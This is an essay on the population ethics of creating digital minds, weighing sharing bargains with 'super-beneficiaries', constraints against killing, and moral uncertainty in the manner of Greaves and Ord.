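Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, doubts that Bostrom is right to spare our galaxy while the others become hedonium. The others become hedonium either way, so the decision affects only ours. By sparing it, Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which Häggström suggests would be far more immoral than anything anyone has done on Earth. Defending the choice on the grounds that the loss is a tiny fraction of the total may be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström admits, though, that he too would prefer to keep the galaxy.

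His objection succeeds if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, because that theory counts the amount of happiness lost, whatever fraction of the total it is. Someone who rejects the theory can reply that the 10⁴⁵ beings never exist, so they can't lose a future as a murder victim does.

Fractions make more sense as the terms of a bargain, where two people who disagree about what is valuable can each ask how much of what they want they would get. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* explores such exchanges between people with different moral views. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes partial moral agreement, combined with trade or compromise, as the most likely way to reach a mostly great future.

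### How sharing could fail

A share that is generous at first may not stay generous, because digital minds can multiply very quickly. For example, a world government might be able to pay eight billion people $10,000 a year each. If a million digital minds arrived with an equal right to the payment, and their number doubled every month, there would be over a trillion of them after 20 months. An equal share would then be about $76 a year, which might be enough for a digital mind to live comfortably, but a human would starve on it.

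Shulman and Bostrom think limits on copying could be fair. If humans could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, we would probably restrict how many babies people made, or require parents to set aside enough money for each one. We could apply similar rules to digital minds without treating them as inferior. Without such limits, the new minds would eventually compete for what remained of humans' share of resources.

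Humans would also need some way to enforce the bargain. Digital minds could outnumber them, outthink them and, in a democracy, outvote them. Bostrom and Shulman add that wars and revolutions might happen at digital speed. If the new minds ran a thousand times faster than ours, a person would have to survive every upheaval in 80,000 years of their history to live to 80.

One solution is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep the bargain and that design their successors to want the same. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered a child to have particular desires. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has no natural default to fall back on and has to give a mind some preferences. That makes it harder to object to choosing preferences at all, but some choices would still be wrong. Shulman and Bostrom warn that consent is poor protection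 for minds engineered to give it, and they advise against creating minds that will probably be miserable, even if those minds would endorse having been created.

Requiring every new mind to support the bargain would narrow the range of minds a little. But minds that agreed about human rights could still differ enormously in what they sensed, thought about and enjoyed.

A strict maximiser, who always wants the greatest total well-being, would resent leaving humans even a 0.01 per cent share. In the earlier example, that share could support 800 billion people at today's level of consumption. If a digital mind took 1/120 as much to support, the same share could support 96 trillion digital minds. She might still accept C to avoid a conflict. If refusing it meant an even chance of A or B, her expected total would be only about half of B's, while C guarantees nearly all of it.

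Once the super-beneficiaries are in control, she no longer has that reason. Under simple utilitarianism, everyone should then transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish, unless humans are still useful. Nicholas Agar has argued that the prospect of such overwhelming claims gives humans a moral reason not to create posthumans. Threats could also spoil a bargain, as Forethought's *Better Futures* discusses. Someone who didn't care about suffering might demand a larger share by threatening to create minds in agony.

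### Constraint, priority or trade-off

If sharing fails, we need a rule for which value gives way. We can test possible rules on three choices, each of which would bring a thousand new kinds of mind into existence. The first would require killing one person, the second would require cutting a health budget so that one person dies untreated, and the third would require giving everyone alive a mild headache.

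A constraint against killing for the sake of a wider range of minds rules out the killing but doesn't settle the other two choices, so it is easy to combine with other principles. By itself, though, it would let a society close every hospital to pay for new kinds of mind.

Under strict priority, range counts only between options that are equally good for existing people. This rules out all three choices, including the headache. Exact ties are so rare that range would hardly ever affect a decision. We could ignore trivial losses, but these add up. If each of a thousand new kinds took an hour of good life from every living person, each step would look harmless, but the total loss across eight billion people would be about 900 million years. A limit on the total loss would prevent this, but setting one means deciding how much existing people should give up for range.

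Strict priority also doesn't guarantee that humanity survives. If existing people don't mind having no descendants, Continuation and Gradual succession are equally good for them. Range then breaks the tie in favour of Gradual succession, in which humanity ends. Addition would be better than both, but only if it left existing people no worse off.

The third rule gives each value a weight and allows trade-offs. It can permit the headache and forbid the killing, as most people would. But at any fixed exchange rate between the two values, enough new kinds of mind could justify any number of deaths. Capping the value of range avoids this. If filling the whole space of possible minds were worth at most a thousand early deaths, no gain in range could justify more.

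A cap of that size could still permit killing one person, so the most plausible rule probably combines a constraint against killing with capped weights for everything else. Under that rule, saving many lives would take priority over a wider range of minds, but existing people would sometimes give up small comforts for that range. The weights could also vary with what people stand to lose, which would fit Livermore's two cases, where variety counted for more in allocating scarce fertility treatment than in allocating lifesaving medicine.

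### Four verdicts on the five futures

The table compares four principles under the original stipulations that the new minds are conscious and have good lives, and that there are enough resources for all of them.

| Future | Total view | Strict person-affecting view | Heteric welfarism | Constraint against killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Joint second | Joint first | Joint fourth | Permitted |
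| Like-for-like replacement | Joint second | Joint fourth | Joint fourth | Forbidden |
| Wider replacement | Joint second | Joint fourth | Joint second | Forbidden |
| Addition | First | Joint first | First | Permitted |
| Gradual succession | Joint second | Joint first | Joint second | Permitted |

Each column relies on further assumptions:

- **Total view:** Addition wins because it contains extra good lives. The other four futures tie because they contain equal totals of well-being.
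- **Strict person-affecting view:** Only losses to existing people count, and never existing is not a loss. The ranking assumes that Addition costs them nothing, and that in Gradual succession they don't mind the absence of human descendants.
- **Heteric welfarism:** This version adds the value of variety to total well-being. It assumes that the new kinds of mind have new kinds of good experience, and that a few more decades of human life add little variety to what history already contains.
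- **Constraint against killing:** The eight billion have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack, and the gains aren't large enough to override the constraint. Nobody forces or tricks people into having no children.

Addition comes first or joint first in every column that ranks the futures, and the constraint permits it. But this agreement depends on resources being abundant. If resources are fixed and the new minds are super-beneficiaries, the total view puts Wider replacement first, because the new minds get everything immediately. Gradual succession comes second, because they have to wait only a few decades, and Addition comes third, because humans keep a share permanently. If that share is only 0.01 per cent, Addition is very nearly as good as the other two, but a strict maximiser would still choose Wider replacement, even though it involves killing.

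Existing people may also lose something in Addition, such as land or political influence. On a strict person-affecting view, Continuation would then be better, however small the loss and however happy the newcomers. None of the principles in the table gives humanity value beyond its members' lives and experiences, so someone who shares Frick's concern for humanity itself would rank Gradual succession lower than those principles imply.

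### Acting without knowing which view is right

Many people see something right in both the range view and the preservation view, and they can often act without choosing between them. Addition is a good aim because it does well on all four principles. Nearly every view opposes creating minds that will live in misery. Someone who may change her mind has reason to keep her options open, and to settle humans' share and legal protections before creating super-beneficiaries, because it may be too late afterwards.

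Sometimes the views conflict and we still have to act. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, consider how to choose when we don't know which ranking of populations is correct. One answer is to follow the theory we find most likely, but if that theory has only a 10 per cent chance of being right, we might choose an option that we are 90 per cent sure is much worse.

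Greaves and Ord focus on another rule, which multiplies the value each theory gives an option by our credence in that theory (how confident we are that it is true). We reason this way about ordinary risks, as when a cyclist locks her bicycle even if the chance of theft is under 5 per cent, because losing it would be far worse than the effort of locking it.

The rule requires a common unit of value. We could assume that the total view and a person-affecting view agree on the value of a year in an existing person's life, and disagree only about whether new people's years count. In one of Greaves and Ord's examples, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people born each century. Everyone alive can give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime well-being to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The sacrifice does 99 times as much good on the total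 view as it does harm on the person-affecting view. Under the rule, we should therefore make the sacrifice if our credence in the total view is more than about 1 per cent of our credence in the person-affecting view.

Larger populations make the imbalance worse. Suppose B is worth a billion times as much on the total view as A is on a human-centred view. Reserving 0.01 per cent for humans, as C does, then sacrifices 100,000 times as much value on the total view as A has on the human-centred view. Anyone with more than about 0.001 per cent credence in the total view should therefore choose B and let humanity die out. If value is capped for range but unlimited for total well-being, the total view also outweighs the range view, and the universe fills up with copies of the most efficient mind.

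MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss this kind of problem as "fanaticism" in *Moral Uncertainty*. Fanaticism doesn't always favour creating more minds. On a critical-level view, adding someone improves the world only if her well-being is above a certain positive level. Greaves and Ord show that 40 per cent credence in the total view and 10 per cent in a critical-level view work like 50 per cent credence in a single view whose critical level is a fifth as high. If the new minds' well-being would be below this lower level, large numbers count heavily against creating them.

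One way to reduce the problem is to give each theory an equal say by scoring its best option 1 and its worst option 0. If we accept Shulman and Bostrom's estimates, and humans die out under B, the scores are roughly:

| Policy | Total view | Human-centred view |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything to humans | 0 | 1 |
| B: everything to super-beneficiaries | 1 | 0 |
| C: 0.01 per cent to humans | 0.9999 | 0.9 |

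C then has the highest expected score for anyone whose credence in the total view is between about 9 and 99.99 per cent. This fits the intuition that someone torn between the views should compromise.

The scores depend on which options are on the list. Suppose we add a universe of misery that is as bad on the total view as B is good, and in which humans also die out. This halves the gap between A and C on the total view, so C beats A only when credence in the total view is above about 17 per cent. It is hard to see why an option that nobody would choose should affect how A and C compare.

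Another approach is to divide resources in proportion to credence, as some donors do when they are unsure which cause matters most. Someone with 30 per cent credence in a human-centred view would then reserve 30 per cent of resources for humans. This works for money or galaxies, but not for the survival of the eight billion people alive today, because each of them either lives or dies.

Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who think this dominance by large numbers discredits the weighing rule. The comparison with the bicycle helps explain why. The cyclist knows theft would be a loss and is unsure only whether it will happen, whereas someone torn between these views doesn't know whether failing to create trillions of minds is a loss at all.

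She could keep the constraint against killing outside the calculation. Greaves and Ord's argument allows this because it concerns which outcomes are better, not what people may do to bring them about. But if she is unsure about the constraint too, and weighs it by credence in the same way, a large enough population might override it.
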